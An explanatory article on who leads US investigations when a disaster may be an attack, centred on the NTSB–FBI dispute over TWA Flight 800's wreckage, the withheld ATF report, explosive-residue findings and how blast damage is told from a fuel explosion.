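# Attack or accident? Who leads an investigation when the cause is unknown, from TWA Flight 800 to the 2003 blackout

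## Who investigates a disaster that may have been an attack?

When an airliner breaks up in flight or a power grid fails, it may take days or months to learn whether someone did it on purpose. In the United States, two kinds of investigators then claim the same evidence. Safety investigators look for the cause so that they can prevent a repeat. For transport accidents, they work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. Criminal investigators look for a crime and, if they find one, build a case for court. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does this for suspected attacks on aircraft. When both inquiries run at the same time, they are called parallel investigations. Serious air accidents increasingly lead to both, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit.

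Someone then has to decide whose needs come first. The lead agency directs the investigation and decides what the others may do with the evidence. Its legal right to go first is called investigative priority, and a transfer of that right to another agency is called a handoff. In May 1999, Andrew Vita of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), a federal agency that investigates many fires and explosions, complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that agencies too often dispute the lead when they reach a scene. He said the outcome often determines whose laboratory gets the evidence. His testimony appears in *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000).

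Four disasters between 1996 and 2003 put officials in this position.

| Event | Date | Deaths or people affected | First suspicion | Eventual finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA Flight 800 | 17 July 1996 | 230 deaths | A bomb or a missile | An explosion in the center wing tank, the fuel tank in the fuselage between the wings |
| EgyptAir Flight 990 | 31 October 1999 | 217 deaths | Open at first; within weeks, a deliberate act by a pilot | NTSB: the relief first officer's control inputs, for reasons unknown. Egypt's investigators blamed a mechanical fault |
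| American Airlines Flight 587 | 12 November 2001 | 265 deaths | Terrorism, two months after 11 September | The tail fin broke off after the first officer's excessive rudder inputs |
| Northeast blackout | 14 August 2003 | About 50 million people without power | Terrorism, among other causes | Untrimmed trees, failed alarm software and operators' mistakes in Ohio, then a cascade |

### Two inquiries with different products

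The NTSB produces a report, a formal finding of probable cause and a set of safety recommendations. It cannot issue regulations, so it has to persuade others to act. Its effectiveness therefore depends on timely reports and recommendations, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999), its report on a bill to renew the agency's funding.

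Safety investigations are therefore normally open. The Board releases its reports, may hold public hearings, and treats what witnesses tell it as public, but it does not release everything at once. Under *Title 49* of the Code of Federal Regulations, in wording that dates mostly from January 1997, officials at the scene may release only factual developments, and only through the Board member present, the press office or the investigator-in-charge. Companies taking part may, however, tell their own people whatever they need to know to prevent another accident, so an airline that learns of a cracked part can inspect its other aircraft before the public hears about it. Detectives have reason to be more guarded, because a suspect who learns what evidence they have can destroy it or make up a story to fit it.

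The rules on who may take part differ even more. The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other modes of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It cannot employ an expert on every engine and fuel pump, so it designates outside organisations as "parties", typically the airline, the manufacturers and the unions, whose specialists join the fact-finding. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the others, and only from organisations whose people, products or activities were involved in the accident and who can supply qualified technical staff.

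Parties to an NTSB investigation may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The NTSB requires their representatives to sign a form acknowledging that they may not withhold information about the accident, and it can expel a party whose conduct harms the investigation. Parties may propose findings, but only the Board's five members vote on the probable cause.

The obvious weakness of the party process is that the people who know most about a fuel tank tend to work for the company that built it, and that company may be facing lawsuits. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a study the NTSB requested from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recommended strengthening the process rather than ending it, along with many other changes to how the Board works.

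A detective would find the system even odder, because it lets possible suspects take part in the investigation. In the Flight 800 case, the FBI considered a bomb, a missile, and whether anyone had intentionally broken the rules on certifying, manufacturing or maintaining the aircraft. If someone had broken those rules, the FBI might have had to charge the same companies whose engineers were helping the NTSB.

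Safety investigators take evidence apart and test it, while criminal investigators must be able to put it in front of a jury. Under its regulations, the Board alone decides which tests to run on the wreckage it holds, who runs them and who watches, and it releases the pieces once it no longer needs them. Presenting a piece in court requires a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the item, when, and what they did to it. An engineer also wants to know where each fragment lay, but can often make up for a gap in the paperwork by comparing the fragment with its neighbours. The same gap may prevent a prosecutor from using the fragment as evidence. Lewis Schiliro, who headed the FBI's New York office by 1999, told the senators that agents kept the negatives of photographs of the Flight 800 wreckage because a court would have wanted the originals.

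Criminal and safety investigations also differ in their standard of proof. The U.S. Code's *Destruction of aircraft or aircraft facilities* makes it a federal offence to "willfully" destroy an aircraft, so a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant willfully destroyed one. The NTSB's regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding, with no adverse parties and no aim of determining anyone's liability. Its members vote on the explanation that the evidence best supports, which they call the "probable cause". The term is unrelated to probable cause in criminal law, the threshold police must meet before an arrest or a search.

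The FBI can finish its inquiry without knowing why an aircraft crashed, but the law requires the NTSB to determine a probable cause for every aviation accident. Schiliro described the FBI's job as determining whether there was evidence of a crime; if there was none, finding the cause fell to others. In the Flight 800 case, the FBI reported after 16 months that it had found no evidence of a criminal act. The NTSB announced its probable cause in August 2000, more than four years after the crash.

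### Why both want to go first

Some tests spoil the material for other tests. A chemist looking for traces of explosive wants to swab a surface before other people handle it, but a metallurgist may need to clean the same piece and cut through it to see how the metal broke. Daniel Campbell, the NTSB's managing director, acknowledged to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in July 2000 that evidence of a crime could be damaged or lost when the safety investigation has priority. He said the Board adjusts its procedures when another agency asks it to. The hearing was published as *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents* (2000).

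Safety and criminal investigators can share wreckage more easily than witnesses. The NTSB most needs to hear from people such as a mechanic who made a mistake, and it relies heavily on them talking freely. It also warns them that their statements are public and that they may bring a lawyer. Once a criminal investigation is open, the lawyer will usually advise them to say nothing.

Campbell had an example in the 1999 rupture of a fuel pipeline in Bellingham, Washington, which led to a fire that killed three young men. A criminal investigation began immediately, and more than a year later the NTSB had still been unable to interview most of the key people who had been operating the pipeline.

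Marshall Filler, a lawyer for aircraft repair companies, described the opposite experience to the committee. He had represented companies in two fatal accidents, one involving cargo loading and the other maintenance. In each, six to eight workers had handled the aircraft, and all of them talked to the NTSB. The FAA was able to send guidance to the rest of the industry almost at once.

Most of the witnesses who warned against prosecutions that day spoke for companies or employees who might face them, and much of their testimony was prediction. Guy Lewis, the US Attorney for southern Florida, answered that criminal charges after accidents were rare and that in two prominent Florida cases prosecutors had become involved only after the NTSB had finished. He said that people who destroy records or lie to investigators leave the government little choice but to prosecute, and that prosecutors can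 already ask a court to grant a nervous witness immunity. His point about timing is fair when the suspected offence is negligence or a false record, because such a case can usually wait. But when a bomb is suspected, the FBI cannot wait a year while engineers examine the wreckage. It will want to question the mechanics, fuellers and baggage handlers from the first day, because any of them could have put something on board.

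### Secrecy and the next aircraft

Criminal and safety investigators can both truthfully say that delay may kill people. Schiliro recalled the fear in July 1996 that someone with a shoulder-launched missile was still at large under the flight path of one of the country's busiest airports. If a design fault had caused the crash instead, every other aircraft of the same design was flying with that fault.

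The two fears came into conflict over a January 1997 report in which ATF investigators concluded that a mechanical failure had destroyed Flight 800. Vita, who had once worked as a designer, thought that as many as 100 similar aircraft in the United States might share the flaw. Vita wrote in a note at the time that ATF was under orders not to give the information to the proper authorities, "for no compelling good reason". Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, offered an explanation based on the Brady doctrine, which requires prosecutors to disclose to the defence any evidence that helps the accused. If the FBI had ever charged someone with bombing the plane, the defence would have received a federal report attributing the crash to mechanical failure.

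The FBI disputed this account. James Kallstrom, who ran its investigation, had objected that the report was premature, but Schiliro testified that Kallstrom sent it to the NTSB within days of receiving it. The NTSB had no record of its arrival, and the file copy of the covering letter was unsigned. Despite the alarm in the note, Vita also testified that NTSB staff had worked with the ATF investigators and already knew what the report contained. The NTSB therefore knew of the danger because individual investigators had worked together, while it remained disputed whether the FBI had officially passed on the report. A written opinion that a crash was an accident can alert a safety agency to a hazard, but it can also help the defence in a criminal trial, so a lead agency preparing for that trial has a motive to withhold it.

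### The law in July 1996

On paper, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gave the NTSB's aviation investigations priority over those of any other federal agency. The Board had to let other agencies participate where appropriate, but they could not take part in deciding the probable cause.

The next paragraph of the same section limited the NTSB's powers. They did not affect any other agency's authority to investigate an accident under its own laws, or to get information directly from the companies and witnesses involved. The FBI therefore did not need permission to open an investigation or interview people. The agencies did have to exchange what they learned "in a timely manner".

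Schiliro listed federal statutes the FBI could use, on terrorism, the destruction of aircraft, crime aboard aircraft and false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Aircraft Sabotage* explains that the central one, in title 18, covers any civil aircraft in interstate, overseas or foreign air commerce, so it applied to an American airliner leaving New York for Paris. Since April 1996 the statute had also covered the destruction of a foreign airliner abroad if an American was on board.

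The statutes provided no way to move from one regime to the other. Congress had given the NTSB priority over investigations of an "accident" without making clear whether the word included sabotage, and had made no provision for the period when the cause was unknown. It had not specified how much evidence of a crime would move the lead to the FBI, who would judge that evidence, or how one agency would notify the other. Congress did not add a handoff rule until 2000. The NTSB and the FBI had a 1977 agreement on accident investigations, but by 1999 both agencies were saying they needed a new one.

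Hijackings already had a clear rule for who was in charge. According to the National Archives, a 1974 agreement put the FAA in charge while the aircraft was in flight and the FBI in charge once an external door opened. Anyone can see a door open, but an unexplained explosion has no such visible signal, because who should lead depends on the cause, which the agencies are still trying to determine.

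By 1999 the two sides agreed in principle on who should lead, but they still disagreed about Flight 800. Grassley said that the law had given the investigation to the NTSB and that the FBI had commandeered it. When he asked whether the NTSB leads until someone determines that a crime has taken place, Schiliro agreed, but added that each case had to be looked at individually. The House committee observed that, without a clear statement from Congress, the compromises between a safety and a criminal investigation might depend on "the circumstances and personalities involved". They might also depend on how many staff each agency had available. In the fiscal year that began in October 1996, less than three months after the crash, the NTSB had 368 staff to cover every mode of transport in the country, while the FBI had already sent hundreds of agents to Long Island.

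## Who controlled the wreckage of TWA Flight 800?

The FBI never formally took the lead from the NTSB. It opened a criminal investigation under the federal statutes on attacking aircraft, and the NTSB opened its own safety investigation. In *Fireball (TWA Flight 800)*, a memoir for fellow retired agents, Kallstrom (2016) called the two agencies partners and recalled an agreement between them. The FBI would stop if the NTSB found conclusive proof of a mechanical, electrical or structural failure, and the NTSB would close its inquiry if the FBI found proof of terrorism that met the FBI's own standards.

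The agreement settled who would keep the investigation once the cause was clear, but not who would control a million pieces of wreckage until then. Neither agency found the proof it needed while the FBI's case was open, and in practice the FBI controlled the wreckage, despite the NTSB's statutory priority.

### Why the FBI came in force

The aircraft vanished from radar at 13,700 feet with no distress call, and pilots nearby reported a fireball. By 4 a.m. the next day, 75 possible witnesses had called the FBI's command post, and people along the shore were describing lights that climbed into the sky. The FBI asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for help, and within two days the agency's missile specialists were sitting in on interviews. Schiliro told the Senate Judiciary Committee that they found many of the descriptions "very consistent" with the flight of a shoulder-launched missile. The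 FBI therefore had expert advice in July 1996 to look for a missile, although investigators never found a trace of one.

The FBI also had a recent example of how to bomb an airliner. Ramzi Yousef was on trial in Manhattan that summer for plotting to blow up twelve American airliners over the Pacific. He had already tested the method on a flight in the Philippines, where he carried the parts of a small bomb through airport security, assembled it in the lavatory and left it by a seat. He timed it to explode on the next leg, after he had got off, and it killed a Japanese passenger. A bomber who copied him could have boarded in Athens, because Flight 800's aircraft had arrived in New York from there that afternoon. The FBI therefore interviewed 349 passengers from the Athens flight, its 17 crew and 86 airport workers. A plot modelled on Yousef's would also have targeted other aircraft.

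The FBI did work that the NTSB did not have the staff to do. At Kennedy airport, its agents found that freight companies often could not say which employee had packed a crate or what was in it. On Long Island, they looked for a place from which someone might have fired a missile, and collected 20,000 records of boats passing under three drawbridges. Local police gave them two months of emergency calls and complaints about suspicious people, boats and cars near the airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash*.

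These are good reasons to start a large criminal investigation on the first night, but weaker reasons to restrict what another agency may photograph or know. Many of the complaints that reached the Senate in 1999 were about such restrictions.

### How the FBI came to run the site

By Kallstrom's count, the NTSB sent five people, later ten, to the Coast Guard station at Moriches, where the FBI had close to 700 agents by the end of the first week. The gap had narrowed by December 1996, when 70 FBI agents and 20 NTSB officials were working on the case full time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *30,000 Questions From Under the Sea*. But the agencies had set up their working arrangements in the first weeks, when the NTSB depended on the FBI even for its telephone lines and mobile command post.

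The wreckage went to an empty aircraft plant at Calverton, about 15 miles from Moriches, where Grumman had built fighters for the Navy. Henry Hughes, a senior NTSB investigator, testified that he and NTSB managers found the site, while Schiliro wrote that the FBI found the hangar through its local contacts and negotiated its use with the Navy. The FBI guarded it around the clock until February 1998, three months after ending its active investigation. The FBI laboratory had a contractor cover the floor and took swabs from the walls, so that chemists could tell whether a trace of explosive had come in with the wreckage.

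Most of the aircraft lay about 120 feet down. Navy and police divers made most of the roughly 4,600 dives before bad weather stopped them on 3 November 1996. By Kallstrom's account, James Hall, the NTSB's chairman, then wanted to end the recovery because it was draining the agency's budget, and to announce an electrical spark in the fuel tank as the likely cause. Kallstrom objected that 30 per cent of the aircraft was still missing, and Leon Panetta, the White House chief of staff, sided with him. The FBI hired four scallop trawlers, put two agents on each, and raked the seabed day and night until the end of April 1997.

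Kallstrom says the trawlers brought up another 27 per cent of the aircraft, and he concedes that the NTSB's conclusion held up. The trawling was still worth doing because it countered any claim that the proof of a bomb was in the missing third. It could also have helped the safety investigators. FlightGlobal reported that the search would include four missing fuel tank probes, which might have shown where a spark came from.

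The FBI also pressed to rebuild a 92-foot section of the fuselage, over the objections of senior NTSB managers, according to Schiliro. That dispute also reached the White House, and the FBI won again, according to *The Ongoing Dissent Over TWA 800* (1999), an American Spectator article based largely on interviews with Kallstrom. So the NTSB's chairman could not impose his view on the FBI on two expensive questions about the wreckage, even though the FBI was legally a participant in his investigation.

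Hall told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, that the NTSB had lost control partly because of Kallstrom's strong personality and partly because of the weak personalities of its own officials at the scene. His explanation appears in GAO's *FBI* (1999), a briefing for Grassley's subcommittee. Hughes was harsher in a written answer to the senators. He said that Robert Francis, the NTSB's vice chairman and its senior official on Long Island, had never attended the daily progress meetings and had given away the agency's authority without, as far as Hughes knew, consulting his staff. Frank Zakar, an NTSB metallurgist, wrote that neither agency had pursued the investigators' complaints aggressively. Francis did not testify at the hearing, but three NTSB officials with different jobs described a similar failure. Their accounts suggest that the NTSB's weak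 leadership contributed to the FBI's control as much as the FBI's own assertiveness did.

Schiliro argued in the FBI's defence that it had followed the rules. He cited a September 1973 agreement between the two agencies, under which a criminal investigation would run "concurrently and in coordination with" the NTSB's. The agreement also provided for FBI staff to join the NTSB's specialist groups and for a complete and speedy exchange of information. The practice on Long Island fell short on both points. Hughes testified that the FBI was reluctant to assign agents to the groups, and Kallstrom and Schiliro themselves told GAO that the FBI had decided what information the NTSB received, and when.

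### Complaints about control

Grassley's subcommittee had reviewed the case for two years before the hearing on 10 May 1999, which he opened by calling the FBI's leadership "a disaster". Three NTSB investigators, a retired FBI metallurgist and Vita then testified against the FBI's conduct or answered questions about it. The two officials who responded for the FBI had seen little of the conduct they had to defend. Schiliro had spent about three weeks at the scene, and Donald Kerr, the head of the FBI laboratory, had joined the bureau only in October 1997. Kallstrom, who had retired, did not appear.

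Michael Marx, who ran the NTSB's materials laboratory at the time, complained about the FBI's control of photography. Signs in the hangar banned cameras. An FBI photographer had to take the pictures and the FBI had to develop them, and Marx never received the ones he asked for in October 1996. This was a serious loss for a metallurgist, because photographs are part of the record of how each piece broke. With the support of the NTSB's head of aviation safety, he eventually brought in his own camera despite the signs, and the FBI relented.

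Zakar had a similar experience in the first weeks. Under a compromise, NTSB staff could take photographs if they wore red vests, and the FBI would return the prints within a day. He handed in one roll of film, then two or three more that included views of the whole hangar taken for his headquarters. For three weeks he checked every envelope in the cabinet where his prints should have been, but he never got any.

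Schiliro agreed that Zakar should have had his prints. He pointed out that the FBI's photo laboratory had handled thousands of pictures, and that missing prints had sometimes turned up in the NTSB's own files. The FBI searched for Zakar's negatives after the hearing but had not found them when Schiliro wrote. Zakar thought that someone might simply have mishandled the film. But he lost it because divided command had forced him to hand it to another agency.

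The FBI's fear of leaks was reasonable. A TWA pilot who was helping the NTSB under the party system took pieces of seat fabric and documents from the investigation for a writer who believed a missile had brought down the plane. The pilot pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and a jury convicted the writer and his wife. The theft justified searching people at the door and restricting cameras, but not failing to return an investigator's prints.

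Zakar also testified that the FBI would not give him a written list of the pieces it had sent to its laboratory in Washington. Officials offered instead to tell him what they had so that he could write it down. Hughes said that all the parties had asked for an evidence log for months and that he still did not know what had happened to some items. Kerr put the number of pieces sent to the laboratory at 116, so the list need not have been long. Secrecy cannot explain the refusal, because agents were willing to read the same information aloud. A prosecutor would have had more reason than anyone to want the log, since it is the core of a chain of custody.

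William Tobin, the FBI's chief metallurgist, told the senators that a supervisor had ordered him to cut 1,000 random samples from the aircraft and put them through a "metallurgy machine". Tobin did not know what such a machine was. He refused, partly because the aircraft belonged to the NTSB's safety investigation and cutting it up would have damaged that investigation. Schiliro acknowledged a dispute over testing but argued that agents could not rely on quick examinations in such an unusual case, and that the investigators in charge had to make the final decision.

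His principle is defensible when a single agency is in charge, but here agents would have used it to justify cutting up evidence that the law had placed under another agency's control. Tobin, who had already concluded from the metal that there had been no bomb, prevented the damage. The FBI also decided to have Brookhaven National Laboratory examine holes in the fuselage. Marx objected that the laboratory had no experience with aircraft wreckage, and his managers at the NTSB kept the dispute from growing by insisting that NTSB staff oversee the work.

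Tobin also said that in 25 years of working with the NTSB he had never seen an investigation like this one. He blamed one dominant personality and decisions by people with similar careers, who heard no dissent. Kallstrom wrote that his agents in the New York office struggled to stay dispassionate because the senior flight attendant on the aircraft was the wife of one of their colleagues.

### Complaints about handling

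Hughes, a former police officer, made most of the accusations of careless work. He had led the team that reassembled the cabin, and he testified from notes he had kept at the time.

He said FBI staff had mixed together victims' clothing and fragments taken from it, and had kept poor records of what came from whom. The standard method is to air-dry wet clothing, photograph it and wrap it in clean paper. The victims' clothing instead went into a refrigerated truck, which ran out of diesel seven or eight weeks into the investigation. The clothes stayed warm for about a day and a half, grew mould and lost their value as evidence.

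He also found seat covers in a rubbish skip, where the FBI had decided to put them. He and an FBI agent sorted through the skip and found whole seats that someone had thrown away by mistake. Kerr later wrote that many cushions had arrived loose and soaked in fuel, and that a blast would have shown most clearly on the metal frames, which his staff had examined. The loss may therefore not have mattered much to the search for a bomb, but Kerr's answer does not explain how seats ended up in the rubbish.

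Hughes also saw an agent from Los Angeles trying to flatten a piece of wreckage with a hammer. He saw another agent use pliers to pull at a fragment lodged in a seat back, leaving tool marks on it. The agent had not photographed or measured the fragment first. Zakar similarly described agents tearing fragments out of a passenger seat. Engineers use the bends and scratches in a piece to work out what struck it and from which direction, and hammers and pliers add new ones.

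Most of this damage came from poor training. Hughes understood that 28 of about 32 FBI evidence teams at the site had little or no training in forensic science, and after a few months the FBI asked him to teach new arrivals a four-hour class. Kerr did not dispute the figure. He told the senators that the evidence teams were only a few years old in 1999, that the bureau was training them heavily, and that NTSB courses would follow. When asked about the clothing, the seat cover and the seat fragments, Schiliro said he did not dispute that mistakes could have happened among a million pieces.

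Clearer command would have helped, since Hughes knew how to do the work but had no authority over the people doing it. But an FBI team acting alone on an ordinary bombing would have made the same mistakes, and those mistakes would have hurt the FBI most. If Flight 800 had been a bombing, a defence lawyer could have used the mouldy clothes and the hammer to challenge the evidence in front of a jury.

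Several other complaints rest on one side's word:

- **Missing seats.** Hughes's team made an inventory and found that seats had gone from the cabin hangar. He said the FBI then caught two or three of its own agents there at three o'clock on a Saturday morning. Schiliro wrote that the FBI knew of no unauthorised entry.
- **Untested seats.** Hughes said that many seats still carried the tags he had used to mark them as unexamined. The FBI maintained that it had swabbed every recovered seat and X-rayed every cushion. Its own figures do not settle the matter, because it gave the Senate one total of more than 2,000 chemical swabs and another of more than 9,000.
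- **Where the bodies lay.** Hughes said that little or no effort went into fixing the positions of victims by satellite. Schiliro said that recovery crews had recorded them.

The press and the senators gave more attention to a psychic whom an agent had let into the hangar. The FBI confirmed the visit and said no supervisor had approved it. The visit embarrassed the bureau, but no witness said it had damaged evidence.

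### The ATF report

The fight over ATF's January 1997 report was about information rather than wreckage. Three of the agency's certified fire investigators had worked at Calverton alongside the other agencies. They concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the center wing tank, and found no sign that a high explosive had set it off. They inferred from the damage pattern that the explosion had started on the right side of the tank, in the compartment second from the rear. The only thing there that might have produced a spark was a fuel gauge probe, so they named it as the probable source, though they could not say how enough electricity had reached it.

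Kallstrom's complaint that the report was premature had some merit when it came to the spark. Vita, who had commissioned the report, had told his investigators that they needed to explain the exact cause, but pumps and probes were still missing when they wrote it. FlightGlobal had reported that two recovered probes showed no sign of arcing. In August 2000, more than three years later, the NTSB still could not identify the source of the spark with certainty. It judged that the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank, which let excessive voltage in through the fuel gauge wiring. The ATF team had been right about the explosion and close on how the electricity got in, though it had settled on the probe by ruling out other sources.

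ATF itself was slow to deliver its report. Vita heard the findings on 23 December 1996 and offered to brief the FBI's deputy director, but the FBI never accepted. The investigators signed the report on 20 January, and ATF briefed officials at the Treasury, its parent department. Although Vita considered the report urgent, ATF did not try to deliver it to the FBI until 13 March, more than seven weeks after it was signed.

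According to GAO, Kallstrom at first refused to accept it. When he did, he told ATF that he did not want it to go to the NTSB. He then called Raymond Kelly, the Treasury official who oversaw ATF, and Kelly ordered the agency to give the report only to the FBI. Kelly confirmed this to GAO. He said he had acted at the request of Kallstrom, a longtime friend, because he regarded the FBI as the lead agency and expected it to pass the report on. (When the first call about Flight 800 came, Kallstrom had been at a dinner in Kelly's honour.)

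The main evidence on whether the FBI passed on the report is the unsigned covering letter of 17 March. Schiliro testified that this was an ordinary file copy and that the signed original had gone to Hall. GAO's investigators examined the letter and decided that it was an original, ready for signature. An FBI official then suggested that Kallstrom might never have signed it and that someone had filed it by mistake. Kallstrom and Schiliro still believed that the report had gone out, but both allowed that it might have fallen "through the cracks". Senior NTSB officials were certain that the FBI had never given it to them. GAO found no proof that the FBI hid the report, but its evidence suggests that the letter was never sent.

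Someone at ATF had unofficially given the NTSB a copy of the report anyway. Kallstrom told The American Spectator that he learned this when he informed the NTSB about the report, and he called the charge of suppression "a bald-faced lie". Vita testified that NTSB staff also knew its substance from working with its authors. Grassley's claim that the FBI had put passengers at risk is therefore weak if he meant that the NTSB had no warning. The NTSB had already recommended fuel tank changes to the FAA on 13 December 1996, five weeks before the date on the ATF report.

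GAO identified a narrower harm. The NTSB had only an unofficial copy of the ATF report, so it could not cite it publicly to press the FAA to make airlines act faster. Support from explosives specialists would have been useful. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case* described the NTSB as almost alone in publicly defending the fuel-tank theory in early 1997, and quoted an internal FBI memo that accused the NTSB of "going off on a tangent" with its December recommendation. Schiliro replied that the memo was an informal note and that the FBI had never tried to delay the recommendation. Nobody has shown that the FAA would have acted sooner if the NTSB had been able to quote ATF.

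Kallstrom's worry about a future defence lawyer was a fair objection to ATF writing the report, but it was a poor reason to keep the report from the NTSB, because the Brady doctrine would have applied no matter who else had read it. The FBI had apparently not told the two federal prosecutors assigned to the case about the report either, though they would have had to conduct any trial. They did not remember it when GAO asked them, and their office had no record of it.

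NTSB officials also had a grievance over a Central Intelligence Agency report, which GAO listed among the information that the FBI withheld from the NTSB. CIA missile analysts had worked with FBI agents for eight months, as the CIA (1997) noted in a letter to Kallstrom that March, and they concluded that no missile attack had taken place. By the end of March 1997 the FBI had two federal analyses that pointed away from an attack, and it kept its criminal investigation open for almost eight more months.

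## How do investigators tell a bomb or missile from an accident?

Explosives and burning fuel damage metal in different ways. A high explosive, such as the military compound RDX, turns almost instantly into hot gas, which hits the nearest metal before the metal can stretch. Investigators look for deep pits and craters, for "petalling", where the edges of a hole split and curl back, and for "hot gas washing", where the gas has scoured or melted the surface. This damage is severe close to the device and decreases quickly with distance.

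Fuel vapour burns more slowly than a high explosive. A flame spreads through the tank, the pressure rises, and the walls bulge until the weakest one tears. Either kind of explosion can bring down an airliner, so the amount of destruction is a poor guide to the cause. Investigators have to look at how individual pieces bent and broke.

The wreckage of Flight 800 had other damage on top of whatever the first explosion had done. Tobin, the FBI metallurgist, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the metal had been through a fuel explosion, a fall of about two and a half miles onto the sea, and corrosion in salt water. Recovery crews could not avoid damaging it further. Each process can hide the marks of the others. Hitting the water may fold metal over a hole or tear a new one, and corrosion may erase the fine detail of a fracture.

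### Looking for blast damage

For comparison, FBI investigators studied earlier aircraft bombings and nine missile attacks in the Soviet Union, Afghanistan and Africa, according to the Los Angeles Times.

None of the recovered structure had the pitting, petalling or gas washing that a high explosive leaves, according to *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), the NTSB's final report on TWA Flight 800. About 5 per cent of the fuselage was still missing, but no gap was big enough to contain all the damage from a bomb or missile. The largest gap near the center wing tank was about one square foot, and nothing had pierced the supports behind it. The seats had no blast damage either. A medical expert who studied the victims' injuries for the Justice Department and the FBI found them consistent with a breakup in the air and a fall into the sea.

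Some holes in the rebuilt fuselage looked larger than they were because the skin had folded away but was still attached. Tobin testified that an FBI supervisor kept showing visitors one such hole, near a forked wing fitting, as if something about the width of a missile had gone through it. Tobin used cardboard cut-outs to persuade him that only an inch or an inch and a half of metal was missing, while the most likely missile was at least three and a half inches wide. The next day the supervisor told the same story to another group, and Tobin tried again with the same result.

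A missile can also explode near an aircraft and pierce it with small fragments. The NTSB's structures team picked out 196 small holes that a fragment might have made, and Boeing fired fragments at metal plates to show what such holes look like. Fast fragments made the metal splash back towards the side they came from and partly melted the walls of the hole. Slower ones bent the surrounding sheet and left no splashback. For a small steel cube hitting aluminium a tenth of an inch thick, the switch from one kind of hole to the other came somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 feet per second.

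Of the 196 holes, 194 had none of the features of a high-speed impact. The other two had some of these features, but the objects that made them came from inside the aircraft and from different directions.

The hardest attack to rule out was a small charge, just big enough to pierce the tank and ignite the vapour, because the burning fuel would have caused most of the damage. In August 1997 the NTSB and a British defence research agency tested small charges on metal of the same type and thickness as the tank walls. The charges left petalling, pitting and gas washing. Investigators had found none of these marks on the tank, and no missing piece of its skin was large enough to have held them all. The NTSB called a small charge "very unlikely", a more cautious conclusion than its unqualified finding that no bomb or missile strike began the breakup.

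### Three traces of explosive

Meanwhile, chemists were looking for explosive residue. *FBI Laboratory Support in TWA 800* (Kerr, 1999) reports that bomb technicians inspected tens of thousands of the more than one million pieces of debris before choosing 116 to send to Washington. Chemists took over 500 of the more than 9,000 swabs and vacuum samples from the center wing tank.

Investigators found traces of explosives on three items from TWA Flight 800. One had RDX, another had nitroglycerin, and the third had both RDX and PETN, another high explosive. The FBI described the items as a piece of canvas-like material and two pieces of floor panel, but nobody documented exactly where the traces had been.

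After the first positive test for explosives, Tobin re-examined the spot where the sample was taken and found no blast damage around it. He had carried plastic explosive as a Marine in Vietnam and knew how easily it rubs off. He urged the FBI to look into the aircraft's history. He suggested that it might have carried troops to the Middle East or been used in a training exercise for sniffer dogs, and both guesses were right.

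By Tobin's account, Kallstrom told him after the third positive test for explosives that the FBI now had proof of a bomb. Tobin replied that the chemists had found the residue inside a cardboard box whose sides were not even bulging, and warned that he would not support a public statement that a bomb had destroyed the aircraft. On 13 August 1996 he wrote to his supervisor that he was "underwhelmed by the finding of RDX". His colleagues had started keeping score, with the bomb technicians leading him three to zero.

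On 23 August the FBI announced that scientists had found microscopic traces of explosive of unknown origin, but said it could not conclude from the evidence so far that an explosive device had caused the crash. On 30 August it announced further traces and repeated the caveat. According to Kerr's summary, neither announcement mentioned the absence of blast damage, which was the main reason for doubt.

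Tobin believed that the FBI would have announced a bomb if he had not protested. Kerr, who joined the bureau a year later, described a careful process in which laboratory staff warned against false conclusions and the New York office agreed on the wording of announcements with the FBI's director, Louis Freeh. The announcements are consistent with both accounts. Tobin estimated that by mid-September the FBI's bomb technicians agreed with him about the metal.

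That month the FAA disclosed that a police officer had used the aircraft to test a bomb-sniffing dog in St Louis on 10 June, five weeks before the crash. He had hidden five samples of explosive in the cabin. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the FAA, the exercise was badly run. The officer worked alone and without enough time, and one of his samples was so cracked that it had lost at least half its contents over two years. He knew he had spilled traces but told nobody.

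He also did not write down the aircraft's tail number, so there is some doubt about whether he was on this particular 747. The NTSB relied largely on interviews in which he told its investigators that he had placed the samples on N93119, the aircraft that later flew as Flight 800. The agency's final report identified the same aircraft. In 2013 Hughes and other petitioners asked the NTSB to reconsider its findings, and raised the residue again. The NTSB's *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014) rejected the petition. It treated the residue and a claim about unexplained "spike-tooth" fractures as outside the scope of a petition because neither came with new factual evidence, but it answered both in an attachment.

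Kerr was too confident when he told the senators that the dog exercise had "solved the anomaly" of the residue. When FAA scientists put explosive on aircraft metal and seat covers and soaked them in sea water, the explosive was all gone within two days. Divers and trawlers recovered almost all the wreckage after more than two days in the water, so traces from the dog exercise should have washed off too.

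The NTSB therefore thought it quite possible that the traces came from military ships, vehicles or boots during or after the recovery. Kerr had testified that chemists swabbed the ships and vehicles to check for this. The NTSB never established where the residue came from. The sea-water tests also undercut an argument against a bomb, because thousands of clean swabs are weak evidence if the water would have removed any residue.

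### How much should a trace count?

Bayes' rule can roughly measure the strength of this evidence. It multiplies the odds of a bomb before a new finding by the chance of that finding if there was a bomb, divided by its chance if there was not. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no investigator used them.

| Evidence so far | Chance of the latest finding if there was a bomb | Chance if there was not | Resulting probability of a bomb |
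|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| A trace of explosive | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| The trace, then no blast damage on the half of the aircraft recovered | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| The trace, then no blast damage on 95% of the aircraft | 1% | 100% | 3% |

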